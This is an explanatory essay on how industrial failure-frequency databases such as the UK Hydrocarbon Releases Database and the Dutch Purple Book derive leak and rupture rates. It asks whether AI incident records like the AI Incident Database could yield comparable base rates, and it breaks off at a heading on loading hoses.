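# Industrial failure-frequency databases and whether AI incident records could supply base rates

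## What a failure frequency is and how risk assessments use it

A failure frequency is the expected number of defined failures per unit of exposure. Engineers start from these frequencies when they assess the safety of chemical plants and oil platforms. For example, *Updated Leak Frequency Modelling Based on the UK Hydrocarbon Release Database* (Bain, 2017) estimates how often flanges, the bolted joints between lengths of pipe, leak on fixed oil and gas installations in UK waters. For flanges up to three inches across, it gives a frequency of 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one leak a year for every 100,000 flanges.

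If 100,000 such flanges spend a year in service, about one of them will leak. Bain counted only leaks from pressurised systems, through a hole at least 1 millimetre wide, that were big enough to meet current reporting rules, so the figure leaves out faint seeps of gas. It is also an average over some 182,000 flanges, so a badly tightened joint on an old vibrating line gets the same 1 in 100,000 as a new joint on a line that barely vibrates. Analysts produce such figures by watching many flanges for a few years and pooling the results, on the assumption that the flanges are alike enough to pool.

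The flange leak is an example of a loss of containment, an unplanned escape of a hazardous substance from equipment, which can be anything from a small leak to a full rupture. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event to occur: flange-years in this case, miles driven or conversations in others. (Process engineers also use the word for the dose of poison a person takes in, which is the sense in Jones (1992), in *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries*. The two senses are unrelated.) The estimate itself is one division:

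frequency = number of events ÷ exposure

Jones calls this the historical approach. The alternative is to calculate the frequency of a big accident from the frequencies and probabilities of smaller failures, using a diagram of how they combine. That helps when nobody has yet seen the big accident, but it still requires figures for the smaller failures.

Few sites have enough history to calculate a failure frequency from their own records. A plant with 500 small flanges would wait about 200 years for its first leak at Bain's rate. Assessors therefore use a generic failure frequency, a standard value for a whole class of equipment. Statisticians would call it a base rate, the rate at which an event occurs in a reference group, used as the starting estimate for a new case. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006), a review of Dutch practice, describes using generic frequencies as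 the most common way to get an accident frequency.

### Frequency and probability

A probability lies between 0 and 1, whereas a frequency has a unit, such as "per year", and can be any positive number. For example, the quarterly counts in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from OEUK, the trade body for the UK offshore industry, add up to 67 hydrocarbon releases in 2025. That is a frequency of 67 per year, which is too large to be a probability. People often use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm when events are rare.

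If leaks occur independently and at a constant frequency λ, the probability of at least one leak in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For one small flange over 25 years, λt is 0.00025, and the probability is also about 0.00025. For a platform with 5,000 such flanges operating for 40 years, the expected number of leaks is two, and the probability of at least one is about 86%. A platform with an ordinary leak rate therefore has about a 14% chance of having no leaks from these flanges in 40 years.

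### From frequency to risk

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) multiplies how often each accident scenario occurs by the probability and size of its consequences, then adds up the scenarios:

risk = sum over scenarios of (frequency × conditional probability × consequence)

The conditional probability is the chance of the later steps given the first one, for instance the chance that leaking gas ignites. The table shows one scenario, with invented numbers, for a platform with 2,000 small flanges, a 5% chance that a leak ignites, and two deaths per fire. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a leak frequency ten times higher.

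| Step | At 1 leak per 100,000 flange-years | At 1 leak per 10,000 flange-years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks per year (2,000 flanges × frequency) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Fires per year (× 0.05) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Deaths per year (× 2) | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A tenfold error in a scenario's failure frequency makes a tenfold error in that scenario's estimated risk, because every later step is a multiplication. The platform's total risk changes by a smaller factor because other scenarios also contribute to it. If they contribute 0.003 deaths a year, multiplying this scenario's frequency by ten raises the total from 0.005 to 0.023, a factor of 4.6.

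The bottom line of the table is one way to express the result. The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a measure called potential loss of life when it decides which offshore installations to inspect first, according to its *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources*. Two other outputs are common on land. Individual risk is the frequency at which a person at a given spot would suffer a given level of harm. Societal risk is a curve that plots, for each number N, how often accidents would harm N or more people. Both calculations use the same failure frequencies as multipliers.

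Failure frequencies affect spending on safety. The international oil and gas producers' association (IOGP) revised its recommended leak frequencies in 2019, and the new values were roughly 60% lower than the old ones. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Safety in numbers*, by three engineers at the consultancy that did the analysis, concludes that calculated risk falls by a similar amount and that safety measures that once looked necessary may no longer look justified. A platform's calculated risk can therefore fall by more than half without any change to the platform itself. Some of the drop in leak frequencies came from fewer reported leaks, and some came from the analysts' own decisions, such as using only the last ten years of data and reassessing which incidents to include.

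Jones warned that risk assessments are generally accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and advised against rigidly applying pass-or-fail criteria to them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when a planning authority needs a yes-or-no answer.

### The industrial sources

Four sources will come up repeatedly.

The Hydrocarbon Releases Database (HCRD) is HSE's record of offshore oil and gas leaks since October 1992. It exists because of the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster. According to Bruce's *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database*, the inquiry found so little information on past leaks that nobody could easily predict the frequency of future ones. *Trends in Offshore Process Equipment Leak Frequencies* (Bain, 2021) counts 5,101 incidents in the public data up to December 2019. HSE also collected counts of the equipment in service, which most accident collections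 lack.

IOGP (OGP in older documents) publishes ready-made frequencies based on such records in its *Risk assessment data directory* (2019). The directory offers these values for onshore plants as well as platforms, although their main source is HCRD. A refinery's risk assessment may therefore well use leak rates from the North Sea. According to Bain's 2017 paper, this is because nobody has data they consider more appropriate.

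The Purple Book, *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), is the Dutch government's guideline for QRA, first published in 1999 and later reissued unchanged. It gives default failure frequencies for equipment such as tanks, pipes and pumps. Some of these frequencies have long and tangled origins, and the defaults were carried over into the Purple Book's successor, RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi versie 3.3* (2015). Uijt de Haag and Ale want QRA results to be verifiable, reproducible and comparable, so that results differ between two sites only when the sites themselves differ. A standard table achieves that even when its values are wrong, because assessors who use the same wrong value will still agree with each other.

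HSE's tables, *Failure Rate and Event Data*, serve a similar purpose in Britain. HSE uses them to advise on building near hazardous sites. They cover equipment failures and outside events such as aircraft crashes and floods.

The people who use these tables know they have weaknesses. In *The major accident failure rates project*, a joint British and Dutch team (Bellamy, Lisbona and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether the two countries could replace their onshore failure rates, which the team described as out of date and of uncertain origin.

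### The AI records

Someone assessing the risks of AI would like failure frequencies for the same reasons. With a rate of harm per conversation or per automated decision, a regulator could compare two products, an insurer could price a policy, and a company could tell whether a new safeguard had worked. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners in government safety institutes, industry, civil society and universities, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. The European Union's AI Act already requires some AI providers to monitor their systems after release but, according to the same paper, prescribes no method for analysing the data. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) borrows a question from road safety, asking whether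 the technology is getting more or less safe on a "miles traveled basis".

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, drawn mostly from news. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. AIID's *About* page gives as examples a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash, and a false arrest after a facial recognition match. According to McGregor, AIID held 6,173 reports in May 2026. One incident can attract many reports, so this figure is not a count of incidents.

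The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically groups news articles into incidents and hazards. Mengesha and colleagues report that such news-based databases hold thousands of records and that AIM's monthly count is rising.

The other three kinds of record are more closely tied to the companies. In misuse reports, AI developers publish selected cases of people they caught using their models for fraud, hacking and similar purposes. Near-miss logs hold events that could have caused harm but did not. Company logs are a developer's own records of how its system is used and of flagged behaviour. No common register covers the three, so they have no meaningful combined size. Company logs are by far the most promising source for a rate, since they can contain both the events and the exposure.

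### What a usable rate needs

The division at the start of this section looks as though it needs two numbers. In practice a usable rate needs five things: a defined event, a count, a known reporting probability, an exposure, and enough events from a stable enough process. The reporting probability is the chance that an event which occurred appears in the record, and it belongs in the formula:

expected count = frequency × reporting probability × exposure

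Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about AI, writing that raw incident counts mix together the tendency to report, the scale of use and the harm per use. Suppose a database logs 100 incidents one year and 400 the next. The frequency is unchanged if use doubled and journalists became twice as likely to report an incident, but it has fallen by 60% if use grew tenfold and reporting stayed level.

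Failure counts depend on definitions, even for physical events such as gas leaks. According to OEUK, UK offshore releases fell 27%, from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025. But those totals include minor releases that companies had to report only under European rules, which fell from 30 to 11. Without them, releases fell 10%, from 62 to 56. AIID deliberately uses a much looser definition, and its editors invite people to submit anything they are in doubt about. That policy is good for collecting cautionary examples, but it makes the number of incidents a poor numerator for a failure frequency.

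Counting cases is hard even when the definition is settled. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the 2025 total must come from the other three, which each described many cases.

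UK offshore operators have a legal duty to report qualifying leaks. Some leaks may still go unreported, but the reporting probability does not depend on what newspapers find interesting. AIID relies on no comparable duty. Its leaderboard lists 3,336 reports for one editor, Daniel Atherton, a little over half of McGregor's total if the two counts are of about the same date. If Atherton stopped contributing for a year, the recorded number of AI incidents would presumably drop. When the reporting probability is unknown but constant, it cancels in a comparison of two years, and Mengesha and colleagues use this to estimate trends instead of levels. This is not enough for a QRA, because the risk sum requires the level.

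Exposure is hard to measure even for fixed industrial equipment. Bellamy and colleagues found that they could count accidents well enough, but when they examined 32 sites for the number of pressure vessels and the amount of pipework, no method gave them complete data. The Dutch team got a fairly reliable count of spherical storage vessels from Google Earth, but satellite images gave only a rough idea of the amount of pipework. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues note that figures on use either do not exist or are not public for most types of harm.

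Lastly, a reliable frequency needs a large enough count from a steady enough process. If events are independent, the standard error of a count is about its square root, so a frequency based on ten events is uncertain by roughly a third, even if the reporting and exposure data are perfect. Bain (2017) asks for at least ten leaks per type of equipment and looks further back in time when the last decade has too few. But the industry has changed since the older leaks occurred. Bain (2021) found that the leak frequency for flanges of all sizes in 2015–2019 was little more than a quarter of what it had been in 1995–1999, a large change for a bolted joint whose design hardly alters. Bain needed ten years of data to collect 18 leaks from small flanges, and an AI developer will replace its model many times in ten years.

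## How offshore leak reports become a leak frequency

Platform operators reported the 18 small-flange leaks behind Bain's figure to HSE on forms. *Offshore release data* (Koutsoudaki, Bain and colleagues, 2019) traces these forms to April 1991, when HSE issued two of them in response to the Piper Alpha inquiry. The law required operators to submit one, which covered the basic facts of a leak. The other covered technical details and was voluntary, but the industry treated it as mandatory and compliance was high. The database starts in early October 1992 because that is when the first completed forms arrived.

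Calculating a leak frequency requires both the compulsory reports, which supply the count, and the technical details, which an analyst uses to decide whether a given leak belongs in it. According to OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics*, operators still must report certain releases by law but supply the detailed data voluntarily.

The same small leak might appear in the record in one year and not in another, because the reporting criteria changed over time. At first HSE gave operators little guidance on how big a leak had to be before they reported it. It issued a clarification in 1996, but the criteria remained subjective and operators applied them differently. The first limits stated as a mass of oil or gas came in 2008 and changed in 2014. The European Union then added its own criteria after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and in 2015 a single form replaced the two old ones.

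By the end of 2015, HCRD held 4,656 incidents, each with 118 fields. Bain's 2017 paper lists eight as the most important: date, installation type, process system, equipment type, equipment size, hole diameter, pressure and quantity released.

### From 4,656 incidents to 1,968

Most of these incidents play no part in the frequencies. Bain discarded 2,688 of them and kept 1,968, or 42%.

| Filter | Incidents removed | Reason |
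|---|---|---|
| Installation type | 391 | The equipment counts cover only fixed production installations |
| Process system | 1,226 | Operators do not normally count equipment in flare, vent and utility systems; drilling and well operations also go |
| Equipment type | 88 | No counts exist for drain openings and drain plugs |
| Hole size | 827 | Holes under 1 mm appear only from 2001–02 and matter little to a QRA |
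| System pressure | 272 | Leaks at almost no pressure have negligible consequences |
| Deliberate releases that caught fire | 4 | The release was not an accident |
| Reporting criteria | 1,270 | The leak would be too small to report today |
| Date | 1 | The leak happened five days before the official start |

The removals add up to 4,079 because many incidents failed more than one test.

The filters for installation, system and equipment type ensure that the leak count and the equipment-years cover the same equipment. Leaks on mobile drilling rigs, for example, are excluded because it was not practical to work out how much of each year the rigs had spent in UK waters, so their flange-years are unknown. Counting the leaks without those flange-years would make the frequency too high.

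Hole sizes were recorded inconsistently. Before 2001–02 the database contains no holes smaller than 1 mm, and Bain could not tell whether operators had left them out or rounded them up to 1 mm. Dropping the smaller holes makes the years comparable, but it also raises the proportion of large holes among the remaining leaks.

The leaks at very low pressure typically happened when workers opened a system that they believed was free of gas. The opening could be as large as a whole pipe, but there was hardly any pressure to push gas through it. If Bain had left these incidents in, a QRA would have treated them as large holes in equipment at full pressure.

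Because the reporting criteria have changed, Bain applied the current thresholds to the whole record. Some of those thresholds depend on whether a leak counts as "fugitive", which is rarely clear from the old records, so Bain assumed that none were fugitive and kept the borderline cases. This filter can remove leaks that operators would not report today, but the record still lacks any that an operator in 1994 should have reported and didn't.

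Koutsoudaki and colleagues show how much the criteria matter. In the full record, leaks involving an equipment failure rose markedly between about 1995 and 2003. Removing the leaks below today's thresholds turned that rise into a slight decline. The increase had come entirely from small leaks, and more diligent reporting would produce the same pattern.

Other analysts have filtered the database differently. For a study of trends, Bain (2021) put back the leaks from tiny holes and the low-pressure leaks, and kept 2,555 of 5,101 incidents. Offshore Norge's *UKCS-data* (2018), a technical note for a Norwegian leak model, starts from 4,561 incidents up to early 2015 and keeps 2,855 as relevant leaks from process systems, before sorting them by size and pressure. None of these selections is wrong, but a leak frequency is hard to interpret without knowing which leaks the analyst excluded.

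### The flange calculation

Eight of the 1,968 selected incidents had no equipment type. Small flanges accounted for 108 of the other 1,960, or 5.51%. In the ten years from 2006 to 2015, the selected incidents included 18 leaks from small flanges and four from equipment that the operator had not named. Bain assigned 5.51% of those four to small flanges:

18 + (4 × 0.0551) = 18.22 leaks

18.22 leaks ÷ 10 years = 1.822 leaks a year

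1.822 leaks a year ÷ 182,187 flanges = 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per flange per year

The figure of 182,187 is the average number of small flanges in service over the decade. It depends on the definition of a flange. HCRD counts flange faces, and a normal joint has two, so Bain halved the count. Without halving, the calculated leak frequency would be half as large. Offshore Norge points out that halving is also slightly wrong, since some flanges, such as those blanked off at the end of a pipe, have only one face.

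The same steps for medium flanges (3 to 11 inches) give 15.22 adjusted leaks on an average of 96,695 flanges, or 1.57 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per flange per year.

Large flanges need a longer period because they leaked only twice in ten years, short of Bain's minimum of ten leaks. The period instead starts midway between the tenth and eleventh most recent leaks, on 12 July 2000. That gives ten leaks in 15.47 years, or 0.647 a year. Dividing by the number of large flanges, about 16,700, gives 3.87 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per flange per year.

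Eight of the ten leaks happened in the first five and a half years. Large flanges leaked about 1.5 times a year until the end of 2005 and 0.2 times a year after that, so the ten-leak average describes neither period. Bain suggested another method for equipment that comes in size classes, which assumes that large flanges always leak at the same multiple of the average flange's rate. Over the whole record that multiple is 1.914. The rate for all flanges in the last ten years was 1.207 × 10⁻⁵, and multiplying the two gives an estimated rate for large flanges of 2.31 × 10⁻⁵.

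| Method for large flanges | Leaks per flange per year |
|---|---|
| Last ten years only (two leaks) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Last ten leaks (15.47 years) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Long-run ratio × recent rate for all flanges | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, though all the estimates use the same forms from the same platforms. I expect most engineers would prefer the ratio method, but its assumption of a constant ratio is hard to check with two recent leaks. The choice hardly matters for small flanges, where the ratio method gives 0.88 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.00 × 10⁻⁵.

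### Hole sizes

A risk assessment also needs to know how big the leaks are, because a pinhole and a severed pipe have very different consequences. Large holes are rare, so counting them directly would give erratic results. Bain instead arranged the leaks by hole size, plotted how often a hole of at least each size occurred, and fitted a curve:

F(d) = C × dᵐ + F_rup

F(d) is the yearly frequency of holes at least d millimetres across. C sets the height of the curve, and m, which is negative, sets how quickly it falls. F_rup is an extra allowance for complete ruptures. The formula applies from 1 mm up to the diameter of the equipment, above which the frequency is zero. (The worked examples in Bain's paper print a plus sign between C and dᵐ, but their answers come from multiplying.)

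For small flanges, a least-squares fit gave C = 7.20 × 10⁻⁶, m = −0.77 and no rupture allowance. With these values, the frequency of holes of at least 10 mm is 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ per flange per year, and the frequency of holes of at least 30 mm is 0.52 × 10⁻⁶. The difference, 0.70 × 10⁻⁶, is the frequency of holes between 10 and 30 mm, or about one a year for every 1.4 million small flanges. A QRA repeats this calculation for several size bands and works out the consequences of each.

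At 1 mm the curve gives 0.72 × 10⁻⁵, 28% below the frequency from the direct count. The fit ignored holes between 1 and 2 mm, because nobody can measure them accurately, and many of the recorded holes are exactly 1 mm. The difference matters little in a QRA because such small leaks add little risk. The paper therefore contains three defensible leak frequencies for a small flange.

The curves are least certain for the large holes that cause the worst accidents. Bain found that different combinations of C, m and F_rup fit the data for large flanges acceptably well. To have enough holes to fit, Bain fitted the curve's shape to the whole record since 1992 but its height to only the last ten years, which assumes that the mix of hole sizes has stayed the same. The British equipment counts also do not separate a 4-inch flange from a 10-inch one, so Bain used Norwegian proportions. Flanges over 20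 inches are rare in the North Sea, and Bain held the curve constant for them. That choice greatly affects the results for large equipment, such as that in liquefied natural gas plants.

### Errors in the records

HCRD's most serious error was in the equipment counts. HSE collected them between 1992 and 1994 and introduced an online system in 2002 for operators to keep them up to date, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering. From 2003–04, the recorded number of every type of equipment stopped changing. Bain explains that operators did not know they were responsible for updating the counts, and that HSE's oversight was too weak to catch the problem. Companies continued to build, alter and occasionally remove platforms, while analysts divided each new year's leaks by the outdated equipment counts.

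In June 2016 HSE issued better estimates, largely by the consultancy DNV GL, which raised the count of medium flanges by 33% for the period from about 2004. For the same number of leaks, that lowers the leak frequency by a quarter. Together with the stricter filters and the ten-year period, the correction put Bain's flange curves nearly a factor of ten below those the same consultancy had derived from data up to March 2010.

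The corrected counts are partly guesses. According to Offshore Norge, the analysts used the average for similar systems when a system had no count, and used a similar installation's counts when an installation had none. Bain had no counts after 2015 for the 2021 paper and knowingly repeated the earlier error by assuming that the equipment stayed constant through 2019. If the amount of equipment fell as platforms closed, the true leak rates were higher than the calculated ones.

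The incident records also contain implausible hole sizes. In 163 cases the hole is listed as 999 mm across, which seems to have been a code for "size not available". Bain changed these to blanks and assumed that the unmeasured holes were similar in size to the measured ones. This probably overstates their size, since the most likely reason for not measuring a hole is that it was too small. In another 49 cases the recorded hole was larger than the equipment it was in, and Bain reduced it to the size of the equipment.

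Offshore Norge reports a subtler inconsistency. A leak normally slows as the pressure falls, so its initial rate should be higher than its average rate. Analysts calculated the initial rate of each of the 2,855 leaks from the hole size and pressure, and for about two-thirds of them it was no higher than the average over the whole leak. At least one of the recorded quantities must be wrong in many of these records.

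Data quality declined after the form changed in 2015. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that the new form's voluntary fields included equipment type and hole size, which every leak frequency depends on. Before 2015, the filters removed almost all the incidents with a blank equipment type, so Bain had to share out only four in the flange calculation. Since then, a substantial number of relevant leaks have had no equipment type or one that does not match HSE's categories. Bain shared these out in the same way, so the resulting frequencies depend much more on the assumption that unnamed equipment resembles named equipment.

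Operators send HSE some legally required leak reports late, or not at all. HSE's *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee* (2025), the minutes of a May 2025 meeting, mentions evidence that operators were failing to report leaks correctly and had reported some only after HSE found them. The probability that a leak is reported is therefore below one, even where the law requires a report and inspectors visit the site. The minutes give no estimate of how many leaks HSE has not found.

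### The Norwegian model

Norwegian risk analysts also used to rely on HCRD, but they now have their own model, PLOFAM. *Process leak for offshore installations frequency assessment model* (Fossan and Sæbø, 2018) updates a 2016 version of it. The developers first tried to set PLOFAM's parameters from UK data, but gave up because the equipment counts were incomplete and the leak records were inconsistent.

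PLOFAM starts from 260 leaks on Norwegian installations between 2001 and 2017, of which the developers judged 217 relevant. According to Offshore Norge, 210 of those happened on installations where someone had counted the equipment. These counts give PLOFAM a better denominator, but its numerator is much smaller. The Norwegian records cover only leaks with an initial rate of at least 0.1 kilograms a second, and they do not include hole sizes, for which HCRD remains the only source.

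Despite the defects in both countries' records, Offshore Norge found similar leak rates and trends in the UK and Norway. The UK rate was about 25% lower in 2012–2016, but errors in the UK equipment counts could explain the gap. The similarity is good evidence that the UK figures are at least roughly right, because the Norwegian leaks and equipment counts were collected separately and from different platforms. It is weaker evidence about rare, large holes. Norway's regulator, Havtil, recorded five leaks in 2025, the same as the year before, and none exceeded 1 kilogram a second.

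### Why leak rates fell, and stopped falling

Koutsoudaki and colleagues count 338 accidental releases in UK waters in 1994, 273 in 2004 and 81 in 2014. The amount of equipment generally grew over the period, so the rate per item fell faster than the number of releases. That number has stayed roughly level since 2014. The table gives leak frequencies from Bain (2021) as a percentage of each equipment type's average for 1992–2019.

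| Equipment | 1995–99 | 2000–04 | 2005–09 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange joints | 177 | 134 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Steel piping | 157 | 145 | 82 | 67 | 43 |
| Actuated valves | 123 | 94 | 90 | 66 | 90 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 73 | 167 | 118 | 25 | 34 |
| Flexible piping | 173 | 95 | 88 | 36 | 105 |

The leak rate for steel piping kept falling, the rate for flanges levelled off, and the rate for actuated valves returned to its level of ten years earlier. The rate for flexible piping nearly tripled, which represents a rise from about four leaks in five years to about twelve. Bain sorted the recent trends by eye, without a statistical test, and warned that rates for equipment with few leaks would fluctuate by chance.

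The physical equipment did not change enough to explain the long fall. For flanges, Bain cites anecdotal reports that companies improved their tightening procedures and that workers followed them more closely. Koutsoudaki and colleagues sorted 4,528 accidental releases from 1993 to 2014 by the causes that operators had recorded, then calculated each cause's share of each year's leaks, which avoids relying on the unreliable counts of equipment. Leaks with a procedural cause, and no failure of design or equipment, fell from 55 in 1994 to 9 in 2014, and from 17% to 12% of the leaks with a known cause. Over the same period, the share from equipment failure alone tended to rise. The team concluded that better management, including procedures, competence and compliance, had driven most of the improvement.

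The evidence for this is decent but not overwhelming. Some leaks occurred because a procedural error broke the equipment, for example when a worker forced a pipe into too small a space. If these are also counted as procedural, the procedural share shows no significant trend (p = 0.80). The team thought the rise in such leaks was probably random, because it reversed under stricter sorting rules. Equipment failures also fell faster than most other causes after 2003, so management explains the first decade of improvement better than the second.

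More recent leaks also have a lot to do with how people look after equipment. *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)* (Wilson, 2025) reports HSE's estimate that about 60–65% of releases relate to asset integrity, meaning the condition of the plant. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* lists failure to seal off a section of plant properly as another main cause.

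Nobody can extend the frequencies to the present with public data. HSE's *Offshore statistics* lists incident records up to 2021, but its equipment file has "1992–2016" in its title and, according to Bain, stops at 2015. IOGP still lists the September 2019 version of its process release frequencies as active. An assessor who uses it in 2026 therefore relies mainly on leaks from 2006 to 2015.

Newer release counts have no denominator. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) gives 85 releases for 2023, compared with 92 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. In May 2025 HSE was worried that performance was "degrading or at best reached a plateau", but by November it was more positive. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases for the first quarter of 2026, against 19 a year earlier. One of the 17, a spill of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on the Piper B platform, was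 major, after six calendar years without a major release. Bain's filters would probably have removed it, because hydraulic oil belongs to the utility systems, and operators do not normally count the equipment in those systems.

A leak frequency therefore describes a particular population of installations and, unlike a physical constant, depends on how they were managed. Bain recommends the 2006–2015 frequencies only for installations whose maintenance and operation match the standards of those years. For others, Bain suggests multiplying the frequencies by a factor chosen by judgement or from the record of the installation or its operator. A failure frequency for an AI system would likewise depend on the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

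The condition matters when companies use a lower frequency to save money. Bain's example is a blast wall, which engineers design to fail less than once in 10,000 years. With fewer leaks, a weaker and cheaper wall meets the same target. This reasoning is sound because the wall doesn't affect how often flanges leak. But a lower leak frequency would not justify cutting back on flange-tightening procedures, because the company could then no longer assume that frequency.

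## The expert judgements behind the Purple Book and similar tables

Anyone with HCRD, the equipment counts and Bain's filters can recalculate the leak frequency of a small flange. The frequencies in the tables for onshore plants can rarely be recalculated in this way. For example, the Purple Book gives a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in two million years, for a pressurised storage vessel releasing its entire contents at once. This figure derives from a count of burst vessels, but the count gives a frequency 140 times higher, and expert judgement accounts for the difference.

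### From steam vessels to chlorine tanks

Pasman (2011), in *History of Dutch process equipment failure frequencies and the purple book*, follows the figure back to old surveys of pressure vessels, most of which held steam. Bellamy and colleagues name the surveys as Phillips and Warwick (1969), Smith and Warwick (1974) and Bush (1975). The count was seven catastrophic failures in about 100,300 vessel-years:

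7 ÷ 100,300 = 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per vessel per year

The surveyors were interested in nuclear plant. When they counted only the failures relevant to it, the frequency fell to 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about two failures in the same vessel-years.

The largest reduction came in the COVO study (1981–82), a pilot risk analysis of six hazardous installations in Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam. According to Pasman, its analysts chose a failure frequency for chlorine vessels by taking the range of values in the literature, dividing it by ten without further explanation, and using 10⁻⁶ a year. Bellamy and colleagues give the COVO value as 9.25 × 10⁻⁷, presumably the same number before rounding.

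At 10⁻⁶ a year, 100,300 vessel-years should produce about 0.1 catastrophic failures. The surveys found seven, or about two after the nuclear screening. Using the COVO value therefore assumes that chlorine vessels burst about 70 times less often than the surveyed vessels did, or 20 times less often than the screened count implies. That could be true, because Uijt de Haag and Ale restrict the value to vessels free of vibration, corrosion and repeated heating and cooling, and steam vessels operate under harsher conditions. But nobody showed that the right divisor was ten rather than three or thirty.

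The Purple Book copied most of its failure data from tables that the Dutch provinces issued in 1994, which split catastrophic failure into types of release. It gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for an instantaneous release and another 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a release that empties the vessel in ten minutes. Uijt de Haag and Ale explain that an instantaneous release is not always the one that causes harm at the greatest distance, so an assessment should include both. This is a good reason to model both, but it doesn't explain why they should be equally frequent, and the commentary on the values cites no count of either. The two frequencies add up to COVO's 10⁻⁶, so an analyst who takes 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the frequency of all ruptures will underestimate the risk by half.

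### Values derived from other values

The COVO figure also became the starting point for other equipment. The table shows how Uijt de Haag and Ale obtained several of their catastrophic failure frequencies. An atmospheric tank stores liquid at roughly the pressure of the surrounding air.

| Equipment | Failures per year | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised storage vessel | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | COVO study |
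| Process or reactor vessel | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Storage vessel × 10 |
| Atmospheric tank, single wall | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Storage vessel × 10 |
| Atmospheric tank, protective outer shell | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Single-wall tank ÷ 5 |
| Atmospheric tank, double containment | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | Single-wall tank ÷ 80 |
| Atmospheric tank, full containment | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | Assumed |

The ratios are plausible, since a process vessel can suffer a runaway chemical reaction that a storage vessel cannot, and a second wall must help. But an error in the COVO figure carries over into most of the other rows, and a reader who sees only the finished table cannot tell that its entries depend on each other. Small-leak frequencies also depend on other entries, because for both pressure vessels and single-wall tanks, a 10-millimetre hole is assumed to be ten times as frequent as catastrophic failure.

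The value for full-containment tanks is exactly 10⁻⁸ a year, and Dutch assessments leave out any scenario with a frequency below that. Uijt de Haag and Ale divided the values for other tanks between two types of release, but they did not divide this one because each half would have fallen below the cut-off and the failure of these tanks would have disappeared from the assessment.

For heat exchangers and pressure relief devices, expert judgement is the only basis the commentary gives. The frequency for pumps comes from the COVO study, with reductions for safer designs based on expert judgement. The figures for road tankers and rail tank wagons are also expert judgement, and the compilers had trouble reconstructing the earlier experts' reasoning. The catastrophic failure frequency for a pressurised tanker is half that for a fixed vessel, even though the tanker is exposed to vibration on roads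 or rails. Uijt de Haag and Ale infer that someone "apparently" assumed that stronger construction more than made up for the vibration. They give a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for a leak through a tanker's largest connection, but say that "the reasoning behind this value is unknown."

The failure frequencies for pipes have better support. Uijt de Haag and Ale compare the COVO frequencies for ruptures with those from a 1992 study, and at a diameter of 150 millimetres the two give 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per metre per year. The agreement is worse for leaks. In COVO, leaks are 10 to 30 times as frequent as ruptures, depending on the diameter, whereas the 1992 formulas give ratios from 2.7 to 15.5. Part of the difference comes from how each defines a leak. The Purple Book uses a ratio of about five for pipes of every size.

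### The British chlorine value

HSE normally uses a catastrophic failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for a chlorine vessel, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ where site conditions make failure more likely. Bellamy and colleagues trace these rates to the Chlorine Siting Policy Colloquium, which Pape documented in a 1985 paper that is no longer public.

In 2006, Nussey reviewed the history of the rates on behalf of HSE. Two inspectors had derived the value, reducing it tenfold to allow for high standards, and it then went through two to three years of peer review. Nussey checked the rates against incident data, possible causes of failure and other published frequencies, and considered them sound.

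This procedure is better than COVO's, because the inspectors gave a reason for the reduction and other people had time to object to it, but the result is still a judgement. Reviewers can agree that well-run chlorine vessels fail less often than ordinary ones, but they can't check the factor of ten without a count of chlorine vessels and their failures. The closeness of the British and Dutch values is weak evidence that either is right, because both include a tenfold reduction that no count supports. The two values also cover slightly different events, since the British one includes damage from external hazards and the Dutch default excludes it.

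HSE's other rates come from various sources. Those for LPG (liquefied petroleum gas) vessels come from a 1983 survey by the industry's trade association. Those for pipes under 150 millimetres come from another paper by Pape, a confidential comparison of 22 earlier sources. Bellamy and colleagues found that many of the studies behind HSE's rates were not openly available, and that the numbers of failures and items of equipment were unclear. Where sources differed by orders of magnitude, HSE had averaged them in various ways.

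Inspectors still make new judgements. When the tables have no rate, CEMHD5's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), from the HSE division that covers chemicals and explosives, instructs inspectors to estimate one after discussion with specialists. It also cautions that HSE's rates were not originally intended for judging a plant's own safety report and may omit factors that matter there.

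### The loading hose

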